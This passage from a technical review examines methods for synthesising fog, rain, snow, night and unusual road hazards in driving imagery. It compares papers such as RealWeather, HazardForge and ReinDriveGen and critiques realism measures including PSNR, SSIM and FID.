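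- At 10 m, 74% of the light gets through, and *I* = 0.2 × 0.741 + 0.8 × 0.259 ≈ 0.36.
- At 50 m, 22% gets through, and *I* = 0.2 × 0.223 + 0.8 × 0.777 ≈ 0.67.

The nearby car is still dark, while the distant one has almost faded into the fog. An editor that adds a uniform, half-transparent grey layer over the picture would give both cars a brightness of 0.5, which is right only for a car about 23 m away.

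The veil also distorts contrast. A wall with *J* = 0.6 differs from the car by 0.4 on a clear day. In this fog, the difference shrinks to 0.30 at 10 m and 0.09 at 50 m, but under the veil it would be 0.20 at both distances. A detector would therefore be trained on distant cars that are much too easy to find and nearby ones that are too faint.

The formula needs an accurate distance for every pixel. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that driving datasets usually provide depth, the distance straight ahead, instead of the distance along the line of sight. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 500 pixels to the side of the centre is 12% farther away than its depth. Missing or wrong depth values cause larger errors. If a depth map assigns a lamp post the distance of the building behind it, the fog hides the post when it should still be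 visible. The 2019 researchers added fog to computer-rendered streets, for which they had exact depth, and judged the results far more realistic than earlier fog added to real photographs.

The formula also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that *A* is the same across the picture. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that a constant *A* is generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them and create halos. Cameras also add noise, which *SynFog* (2024) found is more visible in denser fog once software has stretched the contrast of a real photograph.

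### Why rain, snow and night are harder

The fog formula is applied to each pixel separately and requires only that pixel's distance. Adding rain also requires information about what each surface is made of and what stands around it, because a wet road is darker and shinier than a dry one and reflects tail lights and buildings from elsewhere in the picture. Adding snow requires the direction that each surface faces, since snow settles on a car's roof but slides off its doors. Creating night involves removing the sun's light and shadows, switching on lamps and working out what each lamp illuminates.

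Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWeather4D*, calculate many of these effects explicitly. Their program first estimates the depth, surface direction, colour, roughness and metallic quality of every pixel in a driving video. It uses lidar measurements, or a known camera height, to convert the depth to metres. It then changes the surfaces:

- For snow, it builds up a layer on surfaces that face upwards, adds patchy cover on the ground and darkens the places where snow is melting.
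- For rain, it adds puddles with ripples and draws falling drops, which disappear behind any object closer to the camera.

Next, the program calculates the light. For a night scene, it locates street lamps and headlights in 3D and works out how brightly they light each surface. Finally, a video diffusion model adds the texture of real camera footage. The model starts from a partly noised version of the calculated video and is given the outlines of the objects in it, so it can change the layout very little.

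Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 Waymo scenes, converting each to fog, rain, snow and midnight. Vehicles kept their positions about as well as with Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a large generative video model, with overlap scores of 0.915 and 0.913. Human raters preferred the new method's videos, and the researchers report fewer misplaced hard shadows than with rival methods. They say the method still captures the splash from a passing vehicle poorly. Very dense fog is also difficult, because the method must hide distant objects while otherwise preserving the scene.

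### Editing the street, then adding weather in 3D

WeatherEdit, which Qian and colleagues presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, first uses a diffusion model to give the photographs the look of the new weather. A 3D program then adds whatever is falling or floating in the air.

The researchers trained the diffusion model on 1,237 pairs of real images, one in normal weather and the other in fog, rain or snow. The model also receives a segmentation map, which labels every pixel as road, tree, car and so on. The map helps it put snow on trees and pavements. To stop the street from looking whiter in one camera's view than in another's, the model shares information between neighbouring frames and uses the front camera's image when it edits the side views.

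The program then reconstructs a 3D scene from the edited photographs and fills it with small semi-transparent blobs that represent raindrops, snowflakes or fog and move at a constant velocity. Simulating snowfall across a whole city would take too much computing, so the program keeps the particles in a box that travels with the camera and moves any particle that leaves the box to the opposite side. The user can choose light or heavy snowfall, or a wet road with no rain.

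Qian and colleagues edited eight scenes from four driving datasets. Their main comparisons used CLIP embeddings to measure how well each edit matched the instruction and how much of the original content it preserved. WeatherEdit scored higher on both measures than three general 2D editors. The researchers assessed the moving particles only by looking at examples.

They also trained two segmentation models with the edited images, and scores on real bad-weather photographs rose by 6.8 to 14.9 points. These gains are hard to interpret because the editor's training data included images from both test datasets, ACDC and MUSES. The editor may have learned the look of those datasets as well as that of bad weather. Liu and colleagues also used one of these segmentation models, HRDA, and tested on ACDC, but their edited videos raised its score by only about 0.6 points. The comparison shows how much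 such gains depend on the experiment, but not which editor is better, because the two set-ups differ in other ways.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, WeatherEdit also failed to remove hard shadows from scenes with fog, rain and snow. Its particles may be in the right places in 3D, but the light on the street still comes from the 2D edit.

### Learning from real bad weather

A weather editor can be trained on pairs of images that show the same street, with the same traffic, in sunshine and in snow. Such pairs hardly exist, because the cars and pedestrians have moved on by the time it snows. To create them, *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from real videos of bad weather and generates the clear versions.

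Their training procedure, progressive realism bootstrapping, has four steps:

1. **Make rough clear videos.** An image editor, FLUX.2, removes the weather from the first frame of a real rainy, snowy or foggy video. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 then spreads the clear look over the remaining frames, using depth and outlines from which the researchers have removed puddles and snow-covered areas.
2. **Learn to add weather.** A driving world model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, trains on 4,000 of these pairs. It receives the artificial clear video and must produce the real bad-weather one.
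3. **Learn to remove weather.** The model adds weather to 1,000 real clear videos, and then trains to turn the results back into the originals.
4. **Repeat with better inputs.** The model removes the weather from 3,000 real bad-weather videos. These clear versions contain glare and motion blur, as real footage does, and replace the rough ones from the first step in a new round of training.

At every training stage, the model's target video is real and only its input is artificial. The model therefore learns what rain looks like from footage of real rain, including tyre splashes and the effect of windscreen wipers. The fourth step matters because a model trained only on the rough inputs could mistake sunlight glare for part of the weather and add unnatural precipitation.

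This training still allows the model to invent or distort objects. Ning and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several versions of a video and learns to favour those with higher rewards. A segmentation program called SAM3 marks the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and in the output. For each type of object, the reward is the intersection over union (IoU):

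IoU = area marked in both videos / area marked in either video

The final reward is a weighted sum of the three IoUs. Snow should hide some lane markings, however, and a naive reward would penalize the model for hiding them. The researchers therefore run this stage without a weather prompt. The model then tends to keep the original weather, so most changes to the marked objects are mistakes. They also keep returning to the ordinary training pairs so that the model doesn't lose its ability to change the weather.

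The average IoU rose from 0.54 to 0.69, which is about what a rectangular vehicle shifted sideways by 18% of its width would score. Not every car has necessarily moved this far, because some of the remaining mismatch may come from segmentation errors or from weather that rightly covers an object. The training also rewarded IoU, which makes it a weaker test than an independent measure.

For the main evaluation, Ning and colleagues converted 100 clear-weather videos to fog, rain and snow. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, compared the results with real driving videos and rated them from 1 to 5. The structure score measures how much the layout changed, so lower is better.

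| Method | Realism | Structural change |
|---|---|---|
| RealWeather | 4.99 | 0.04 |
| AutoAWG | 4.82 | 0.03 |
| IntrinsicWeather | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 4.16 | 0.02 |
| WeatherEdit | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 2.24 | 0.01 |

Wan2.1-VACE, a general video editor, changed the structure least but had by far the worst realism. As with FLUX.1 Kontext, preserving the structure did not make the result realistic. RealWeather averaged 4.99, so nearly every video got the top mark. This is strong evidence that it avoids the gross errors listed in the scoring instructions, such as a dry road in the rain, fog of equal strength at all distances or snow that never settles, but the scale cannot measure subtler faults.

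Users control RealWeather mainly through text and cannot specify where puddles form or whether snow covers a particular lane. It produces about 2.5 frames per second on eight high-end processors, which is fast enough for making datasets but far too slow for real-time use.

### Redrawing the scene from its layout

Some systems change the weather in a photograph by keeping only its layout and having an image generator redraw the scene. This removes the old shadows, but the generator may lose or deform objects.

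*FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to create conditions missing from the driving dataset. Developers usually adapt a general image generator by continuing its training on driving pictures. The researchers argue that this erases some of what the generator had learned. If the driving pictures contain no snow, the adapted model becomes worse at drawing it.

FrozenDrive therefore leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged, or "frozen". A separate network called ControlNet learns to steer it with a detailed road map, 3D boxes around the objects, depth from lidar, the camera's identity and its movement since the previous frame. The text prompt sets the weather. The frozen model processes all the camera views together to keep them consistent, and it also receives the previous frame for reference. ControlNet trains on the usual task of predicting noise, with extra weight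 on pixels of rare objects. This weighting raised a detector's average precision (AP) for motorcycles in the generated pictures from 0.4 to 10.0.

Objects in the generated scenes are still harder to detect. When Jeong and colleagues ran a detector on real nuScenes images and then on FrozenDrive's versions of the same scenes, the detector's mean AP fell from 37.98 to 21.87. For bicycles, AP fell from 36.07 to 9.2, and for construction vehicles from 11.41 to 0.7. FrozenDrive had the best detection result of the eight generators compared. The lower resolution of the generated images may explain part of the drop, but a developer who reuses the original labels would still have many boxes around objects that the detector can no longer recognise.

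The images were still useful for training. When a driving model was trained with FrozenDrive's night scenes, its mean AP for detection on 12 real night scenes rose from 6.62 to 18.15. Scenes from a rival generator, MagicDrive-V2, raised it to 12.68. On 12 rainy scenes, the model scored 31.60 without synthetic images, 35.15 with FrozenDrive's and 33.93 with MagicDrive-V2's. Comparing the two generators is fairer than comparing either with the baseline, because the models with synthetic images also trained for 20 more rounds than the baseline.

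FrozenDrive had real night and rain scenes in its training data but no snow, so snow is the real test of the frozen generator. Here the only measurement is how well the pictures match descriptions of snow according to CLIP:

| Images | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.195 |
| Real photographs of the condition | 0.256 | 0.266 | 0.271 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.218 |
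| FrozenDrive | 0.260 | 0.275 | 0.251 |

FrozenDrive comes much closer to real snow than its rival, which supports the argument for freezing the generator. But both systems score better than real photographs of rain and night. This can happen when exaggerated weather matches the text description more closely than real weather does.

*AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the conditioning inputs can contradict one another. The system redraws a photograph from a segmentation map, a depth map and an edge map. For a tree, the depth map may show a smooth shape while the edge map is full of fine lines. When a generator is conditioned on both, the shape can collapse. Noguchi adds a module that scores the three inputs at each position on a coarse grid and passes on only the best one.

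Noguchi trained the system on 146,809 driving images and tested it on 3,048 Waymo photographs, changing both the weather and the time of day. The module reduced the depth error from 33.0 to 27.8 and slightly improved how well segmentation and edges matched. In one snowy example, the module kept the distant road continuous, whereas without it the road broke into steps.

The results for individual objects are poor. Noguchi ran a detector on each original and its edited version, and measured their agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when both contain the same detected objects and 0 when none match. The module raised the score from 0.089 to 0.107. Some objects may be hard to detect because the new scene is dark or foggy, but the paper also shows a vehicle that disappeared or turned into something else. Noguchi writes that object preservation improved steadily with training, but the version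 without the module scored 0.137 after 30,000 steps and 0.089 after 60,000. The evidence that the module protects objects is therefore weak, and Noguchi did not test whether the pictures improve a driving system.

All of the inputs also conflict with the new weather, so choosing between them can't fix the problem. An edge map from a clear photograph includes the windows of a distant building, which dense fog should hide. Ning and colleagues describe a related problem for methods that rely on geometry alone, which is that snowbanks and reflections in puddles create shapes that the clear scene didn't have.

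### The severe conditions they tested

| Method | Measured | Shown only in examples |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherEdit | Fog, rain, snow | Different strengths of each |
| RealWeather | Fog, rain, snow | Night, dense snowfall with large puddles |
| FrozenDrive | Rain, night; snow only by its match with text | Varied weather and styles from text prompts |
| AtteConDA | Fog, rain, snow, twilight and night, all in one average | Rain, snow |

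Weather editing has improved, but none of the four papers reports a test on hurricanes, tornadoes or floods. DALL-E 2's worst failures in 2023 were hurricanes and tornadoes, not fog, rain or snow, so the improvement concerns a different part of the problem.

The gap exists because these methods learn from real examples. Researchers have thousands of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, which they can use as training targets and for comparison. RealWeather needed 7,000 real videos of bad weather. Nobody could easily collect as many videos of hurricanes from behind a windscreen, and Ning and colleagues leave floods, fires and other extreme events to future work. A general model such as FrozenDrive's could try to generate a hurricane from a prompt, but it would depend on what it had learned about hurricanes from its original training images.

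Floods may be the easiest of the three to add, because still water is level and a program can calculate where its surface lies. Qian and colleagues cite ClimateGAN (2022), which paints water with reflections into a photograph, and ClimateNeRF (2023), which adds water to a 3D reconstruction. But ClimateNeRF works only for static scenes, and a driving video also needs waves and spray around moving cars.

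Semantic preservation is also hard to apply to hurricanes and tornadoes. A hurricane bends trees, blows debris across the road and may bring down a traffic light, so an editor that leaves every object in place produces only heavy rain. For a tornado, the model has to add a huge new object and place it at a believable distance.

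## Placing unusual objects and events in a scene

A deer or a fallen tree on the road needs a position, size and orientation, which text prompts convey poorly. Developers can instead mark a place in a real photograph and have an image-editing model draw the object there, but the model still has to infer the object's size, its contact with the road and its shadow. They can also arrange objects in a 3D scene and use a rough render of it to guide an image generator. This fixes the objects' position and size, but the generator may have to draw views that are rare in its training data.

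### Pedestrians who did not match the request

In *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios*, Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues (2024) added pedestrians to photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. A segmentation program found the road and pavements, and the pipeline centred a rectangular mask on a random pixel in those areas. A version of Stable Diffusion then filled the mask, guided by a stick-figure pose and a prompt. The prompts combined age, gender, skin colour, shirt colour and action in 112 ways.

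The mask's width and height came from a few preset pairs, and the researchers describe no step that matches them to the distance. A mask sized for a 1.8 m adult at 20 m would produce a figure only 0.9 m tall at 10 m.

Some of the finished images contained no pedestrian. In others, the shirt was white instead of brown, or the shoes were red when the shirt should have been. The researchers therefore had CLIP classify each pedestrian on the five attributes, and kept an image only if all five matched the request. They kept 649 of 1,439 images and rejected 55%.

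The generator's error rate was much lower than that, at about 31%. A human check of a tenth of the images found that 69.2% of the unfiltered ones showed a pedestrian with the right attributes, compared with 87.5% after filtering. The filter caught about 37 of the 44 bad images in the unfiltered sample, but it also discarded about 41 of the 99 good ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues accepted this loss because new images are easy to generate.

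CLIP also encoded the prompts for the generator, so an error in CLIP could affect the image and the check in the same way. CLIP recognised brown in only 5% of the images that should have shown brown shirts. It is unclear from that figure alone whether the generator or the classifier was at fault. Neither the CLIP check nor the human check covered the pedestrian's size, shadow or contact with the ground.

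### HazardForge: rules for the mask

*Towards Safer Mobile Agents* (Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto, 2026) replaced the random location with layout rules. Its pipeline, HazardForge, starts from 400 photographs, half from a driving benchmark and half from a benchmark for guide-dog robots. Each photograph has a known safe direction (left, straight on or right). HazardForge divides the picture into three vertical strips, one for each direction, and adds hazards so that the safe direction should stay safe.

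- **Static:** Objects facing the camera block the two unsafe strips.
- **Motion:** An object in the middle strip faces away from the safe side. If the safe direction is right, for example, the prompt asks for a deer facing left.
- **Intrusion:** An object enters from the side of the frame. The pipeline first extends the photograph sideways, then inserts the object across the old edge and crops the extension away, which leaves a partly visible object. A second object stands in the middle.
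- **Distance:** A faraway object appears in the safe strip and nearby objects in the others. A program finds the vanishing point, and the mask for the faraway object covers a narrow band around that height.

The band for the distance scenario is

|*y* − *y*ᵥ| ≤ *d* · *H*

where *y*ᵥ is the height of the vanishing point in the picture, *H* is the height of the picture and *d* is a setting between 0 and 1. If the band reaches 60 pixels below the horizon, an object standing on a flat road inside it must be at least 25 m away, for a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The band doesn't fix the object's size. A fox that filled all 120 pixels of it would be 3 m tall. HazardForge deals with this only by adding a request to the prompt to make the object smaller.

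A VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B, then compares the masked area before and after the edit. It labels the object as complete, incomplete or not generated, and identifies the direction the object faces. The pipeline keeps the image if the object is complete and faces the requested direction. A giant fox, or one without a shadow, could pass both checks.

The 7,254 accepted images form a benchmark called MovSafeBench, which covers 13 categories of object. Four are normal (people, motorcycles, bicycles and cones) and nine are anomalous (rocks, debris, roadkill, dogs, cats, deer, foxes, pigs and raccoons).

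Taniguchi and colleagues don't report a rejection rate or the number of attempts, but their image counts allow a rough estimate. If they tried each category once on every photograph, they made 5,200 attempts per scenario. The 3,093 static images would then be 59% of the attempts, and the 1,181 distance images 23%. The counts also differ widely between categories, with 350 static images of cones but only 27 of bicycles.

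The researchers used the benchmark to test whether seven VLMs could choose the safe direction. Three people answered the same kind of question on a sample of the images.

| Scenario | Images | People correct | VLMs correct, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 400 | 61.1% | 55.6% |
| Static | 3,093 | 86.1% | 45.1% |
| Motion | 981 | 87.8% | 24.8% |
| Intrusion | 1,999 | 77.8% | 46.4% |
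| Distance | 1,181 | 72.8% | 37.3% |

The VLMs averaged 43.4% with normal objects and 40.4% with anomalous ones. Adding any object lowered their accuracy about four times as much as making the object unusual did. They did best with rocks, at 47.8%, and worst with cats, at 34.8%. But rocks never appear in the motion scenario, which was by far the hardest, so the comparison between individual objects isn't quite fair.

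Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that VLMs struggle to understand motion. Part of the low score may instead come from a habit of answering "straight on". That answer is never right in the motion scenario, so a model that habitually gives it would score close to zero. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, one of the seven models, got 62.1% of the static images right and 2.0% of the motion images.

People did better on the edited images than on the originals, because the new objects blocked the wrong directions. This is evidence that the layouts were legible, but not that they were realistic, since an object of implausible size, such as a 3 m fox, would also block a lane. The researchers collected no realism ratings and had no real photographs of the same hazards for comparison, so artefacts in the images may also have contributed to the VLMs' errors.

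### CoLT-Drive: positions marked by hand

A strip of the picture only roughly matches a lane. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from 29 driving photographs, each with a free stretch of road about 15 to 35 m ahead. Annotators marked coordinates for the left, centre and right of the car's own lane, and the method did not rely on masks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image then received the photograph, the coordinates and an instruction to add one object and change nothing else.

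The 50 types of object include a person in a wheelchair, a loose wheel, an open manhole, a mudslide and a plastic bag. Tang and colleagues grouped them by how a driver should respond. Some look alike but call for different responses. For instance, a car should slow down and steer around an upright cardboard box, but can drive over a flat sheet of cardboard. If the model draws the sheet even slightly too thick, it becomes an obstacle.

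The finished benchmark has 3,536 images, 1,768 with the surrounding traffic and 1,768 versions of them without it. When an image failed, the researchers regenerated it from the original photograph so that errors didn't build up over repeated edits. They don't report how often this happened.

Some misplaced objects stayed in the benchmark. If an object was outside the car's path, the reviewers changed the correct answer to "keep speed, keep lane". This makes the label match the image but leaves the placement error unrecorded.

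Five raters then judged 250 of the synthetic images and 75 real photographs of unusual road situations, without knowing which were which. They scored visual realism and plausibility from 1 to 5.

| Images | Realism | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 250 synthetic | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| 75 real | 4.58 | 4.63 |

These scores are high, and 91.2% of the synthetic images had a median score of at least 4 on both scales. The real photographs still scored higher, by more than the statistical uncertainty, and Tang and colleagues do not claim that the two sets look equally real.

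The raters saw only accepted images, so their scores apply to Gemini's output after human selection. The researchers had also excluded starting photographs with severe blur, glare or bad weather. The result is good evidence that a 2026 image editor can put a convincing object on a clear road when people discard its failures. It doesn't show how convincing the editor's first attempts are, or how well it handles severe weather, such as a fallen tree in a hurricane.

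A separate comparison suggests that the remaining flaws don't distort tests much. The researchers ran 13 models on the 75 real photographs and on 75 synthetic images from matching categories, and the two model rankings had a correlation of 0.93. After fine-tuning on everyday driving, one small VLM's score fell by a similar amount on the full benchmark (from 50.3% to 32.4%) and on the real photographs (from 49.3% to 30.7%). With only 75 real photographs, small differences between models could be due to chance.

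### How filtering hides the error rate

Let *e* be the share of a generator's images that are bad, *c* the share of bad images that a filter catches, and *k* the share of good images that it keeps. The share of bad images left in the dataset is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*k*]

With the 2024 pedestrian figures (*e* = 0.31, *c* = 0.84, *k* = 0.59), this gives about 11%, close to the 12.5% found in the human check of the filtered set.

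Suppose that careful reviewers catch 95% of the bad images and keep all the good ones. A generator that fails 10% of the time leaves 0.6% bad images in the dataset, and one that fails half the time leaves 4.8%. A sample of 250 images would then contain one or two bad images from the first generator or about twelve from the second, and average ratings could be similar. The difference is clearer in the number of attempts per accepted image, which is 1.1 for the better generator and 1.9 for the worse one. Without that number, readers of the HazardForge and CoLT-Drive papers cannot calculate the error rates of the editing models.

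### From a simulator's layout to a photograph

A driving simulator gives every object a definite position in 3D, but its images look artificial. *SimGen* (Zhou, Simon and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator for the layout and diffusion models for the appearance. The simulator renders a depth map and a segmentation map of the scene, and the diffusion models turn these into a street image in the style that a text prompt describes.

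These maps can make images unrealistic if the generator follows them too literally. The simulator has few 3D models and almost no background, so its depth map may show nothing where a real street has houses and trees. SimGen therefore repairs the maps first, using a diffusion model trained to produce realistic depth and segmentation maps from text. It adds noise to the simulator's maps, which blurs the crude details but leaves the rough layout, and the model then removes the noise. A second diffusion model generates the final image from the repaired maps. Adding too little noise preserves the simulator's crude shapes, while adding too much lets objects shift out of position.

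The training data included 120 hours of driving videos from YouTube, filmed in 71 cities. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version on nuScenes alone. When they asked that version for a desert, mountains or a blizzard, its images reverted towards the usual look of nuScenes, so exact placement did not make up for appearances missing from the training data.

Placement also became less accurate when SimGen turned layouts into images. In ordinary traffic scenes from nuScenes, a detector's average precision was 47.0 for cars and 21.4 for trucks on the real images, but 41.0 and 19.6 on SimGen's versions of the same layouts. SimGen can also turn dangerous simulated manoeuvres, such as sudden braking or a car cutting in, into realistic-looking sequences, but the researchers show these only as examples.

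### ReinDriveGen: changing the path of a recorded car

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, built the 3D scene from a real drive instead of a simulator. A user can then make a recorded car spin, roll over or crash. The system works in five steps:

1. **Collect the points.** The program combines lidar points from all 200 frames of a Waymo recording into one 3D background. It gathers each vehicle's points separately, with the help of labelled 3D boxes. Pedestrians and cyclists change shape as they move, so for them it uses only five neighbouring frames. The camera images supply the colours.
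2. **Complete the vehicles.** Lidar records only the sides of a car that face the sensor. A separate network predicts the missing surfaces, and the program leaves these new points black.
3. **Edit the paths.** The user moves or turns a vehicle, a pedestrian or the camera itself.
4. **Render the condition images.** The program projects the points into the camera's view. The result is a rough picture with black patches wherever it has no points or no colour.
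5. **Generate the video.** A video diffusion model receives the rough pictures and one real frame from the recording. It fills the gaps and adds texture, light and shadows.

The 3D scene determines where the car is and which way it points, which removes much of the guesswork behind wrong sizes and headings. But the video model learned from pairs of rough pictures and real videos, and real videos exist only for the paths that the cars actually took. A spinning car turns surfaces towards the camera that are black because they were never recorded, at angles and with overlaps that the training pairs hardly contain. The edited scene is therefore out-of-distribution for the video model, and nobody can film the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the background mostly survived such edits, while the vehicles came out with distorted shapes, odd textures and implausible lighting.

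Their remedy is further training that needs no real video of the edit. It relies on a preference model that can tell a well-drawn car from a badly drawn one. To make examples for this model, the researchers generated each scene three times, guided by a rough picture for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Cars looked worse as the guidance became sparser, so crops of the same car formed ready-made pairs of better and worse images. The preference model learned from these pairs to estimate the probability *P* that one crop is better than another.

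For each unusual edit, the generator then makes 16 videos. The preference model compares every car crop with its counterparts in the other 15 videos, and crop *i* receives the reward

*R*ᵢ = (number of the other 15 crops for which *P* > 0.85) / 15

A crop that clearly beats nine others gets a reward of 0.6. The program averages these rewards over the video, giving large cars more weight. Training then pushes the generator towards videos with high rewards. The researchers used 20 edits, including spins, turns and rollovers.

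The evidence is weaker for the unusual edits than for the ordinary ones, because neither of the following tests put a car in a strange position. In a lane-change test that moved the camera 4 m to the left, the system scored 0.549 for overlap of vehicle positions, and the best rival scored 0.495. In another test, which moved a car 5 m sideways in five scenes, the system beat two rivals on image quality.

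For spins and rollovers, Zhang and colleagues report rising scores from their own preference model, which also supplied the rewards. A generator can raise such scores by exploiting the model's quirks. The preference model picked the better crop in 95% of test pairs, but those pairs came from the same sparse-guidance method. The researchers show examples in which the cars look better after training, but no human raters compared them.

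The reward also depends only on crops of vehicles, which may cut off much of a long shadow on the road. The user decides what the car does, so the system will render impossible paths too. For example, a car spinning on the spot at motorway speed could be spatially coherent but still implausible.

### Gen-NCAP: a layout planned by a VLM

ReinDriveGen rearranges road users that were present in the recording. The simulator in *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can add new ones from a text description. An image generator draws the object, and another model turns the drawing into a 3D object. GPT-4o chooses the object's dimensions by comparing it with labelled objects in the scene. It also uses the camera image and a top-down map of the existing road users to output a series of positions for the new object.

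The layout is then only as accurate as GPT-4o's estimates. In the paper's overview diagram, the size for a white car is 2.8 by 1.6 by 1.2. If these are metres and not placeholder values, the car is more than a metre and a half shorter than an ordinary saloon and lower than most sports cars. A renderer would draw it in correct perspective but at this unrealistic size.

The new car's height is another weak point. GPT-4o plans the path in two dimensions, and the published formula sets the height to zero relative to the test car. This is harmless on a flat road, but if the road 20 m ahead is half a metre higher, the new car sinks half a metre into it, unless a later step that the researchers don't describe corrects the height.

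Li and colleagues tackle the visible join between the new object and the reconstructed street. They trained a video model to repair damaged footage, using pairs of clean and damaged clips, and made some of the damaged versions by replacing real cars with generated 3D copies. The repair step lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones, from 77.97 to 48.48. The lower FID means that the images as a whole became more like photographs, but not that the objects have the right size or follow a sensible path.

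The benchmark contains 300 scenarios of eight types, all from 47 nuScenes clips. The researchers report no rejection rate and no check on whether the planned layouts are plausible. When they fine-tuned a driving model on the generated data, its collision rate in another simulated benchmark fell from 90% to 85%. The scenes can therefore be useful for training despite these gaps, at least when the model is tested in simulation.

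### Waymo's elephant and tornado

*M⁴World* (2026), a driving world model, generates both camera and lidar output and lets a user set each road user's 3D position, category and appearance. Its developers leave to future work both wider coverage of rare events and tests in which a driving system reacts to the generated scene.

Waymo's world model also accepts a layout of the road and its users, but the announcement lists the rare scenes, such as the tornado and the elephant, as examples of language control. The clips that attract the most attention therefore seem to come from language prompts, which specify the least geometry of the model's controls, so they show little about how precisely an engineer could place an elephant in a particular lane.

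Waymo's evidence of realism consists of captioned clips and interactive 3D views. In the caption to a clip of the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow, Waymo points out the car's own shadow. Other clips show a lorry facing the wrong way across the road, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Waymo doesn't report human ratings, a comparison with real recordings of similar events, or the number of clips it discarded. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, repeats the company's own description of the simulated worlds as realistic.

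The 3D view of the elephant is the most informative of these demonstrations. Lidar points include distances, so they give the elephant a definite size, which a single picture may not. The same model generates the pictures and the points, so agreement between them would show consistency rather than accuracy. The announcement doesn't give the elephant's height in metres, which would have been a simple test of both.

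## Measuring realism by comparison with real images

Unlike Waymo's announcement, most academic papers on driving generators include measurements of realism, usually from programs that compare generated images with photographs. These programs are cheap to run and produce the same result for the same images, whoever runs them. But they need real images for comparison, which are hard to get for scenes that cameras seldom record.

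### Pixel measures

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compare a picture with one particular reference picture. PSNR puts the root mean squared error between the two on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

In the earlier example of the pedestrian who loses their head, the PSNR falls only from 11.23 to 11.22 decibels.

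SSIM compares each small window of one picture with the window at the same location in the other, and averages the results:

SSIM = (2*m*₁*m*₂ + *a*)(2*c* + *b*) / [(*m*₁² + *m*₂² + *a*)(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *b*)]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the spreads of their pixel values. The covariance *c* is high when both windows are bright in the same places, and the small constants *a* and *b* prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If a generator draws an otherwise perfect zebra crossing one stripe's width to the side, white falls where the reference has black, so the covariance is negative and those windows score close to −1.

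Both measures suit tasks in which every pixel has a correct value, such as restoring a compressed photograph. Such measures revealed so little about WEDGE partly because a generated image of a hurricane has no correct pixel values to compare against.

### FID and the blizzard that loses

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images instead of two pictures. A program passes every image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to recognise the objects in a large photograph collection called ImageNet, and keeps an embedding of 2,048 numbers per image. It then calculates the mean *m* of each set's embeddings and their covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe the result as the distance between two bell-shaped distributions with these means and covariances:

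FID = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + Tr[*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½]

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If each image had an embedding of only one number, with spread *s*, the formula would shrink to

FID = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

Suppose that this number measures how white and blurred a street looks, and that the reference photographs, all taken in clear weather, have mean 0 and spread 1. A generator that draws faithful blizzards produces images with mean 3 and spread 1, so its FID is 9. Another generator, also prompted for a blizzard, produces slightly hazy streets with mean 0.5 and spread 1, so its FID is 0.25. A lower FID is supposed to be better, so the second generator gets the better score even though its images don't show a blizzard.

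Against real blizzard photographs with mean 3 and spread 1, the faithful set would score 0 and the hazy streets 6.25. If only a fifth of the reference photographs show blizzards and the rest are clear, the reference has mean 0.6 and spread 1.56, and the hazy streets still get the better score, 0.33 compared with 6.08 for the faithful set.

A fair test of realism needs many real photographs of the rare condition, and a developer who had them would have less need for a generator. Some rare events, such as accidents, have been recorded. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) evaluates generated videos of both accidents and routine driving against paired real recordings. Nobody seems to have assembled a comparable reference set of hurricanes or tornadoes seen through a windscreen.

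### What else changes the score

Small samples raise FID even when nothing is wrong with the images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few thousand images give only a rough estimate of them. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared sets of real photographs from the same source and found an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. According to *F?D* (2023), an accurate estimate takes at least 50,000 images. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the error also differs between generators, so a comparison at equal sample size can still rank them in the wrong order.

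*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced an alternative, Kernel Inception Distance (KID), whose expected value does not depend on the number of images. KID still needs a reference set of real images.

Inception-v3 is another source of error because it was trained to recognise objects, which requires ignoring differences that don't change what an object is. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that recognition networks learn to disregard texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people notice. Inception-v3 also averages its features over the whole image, which discards much of the information about where things are.

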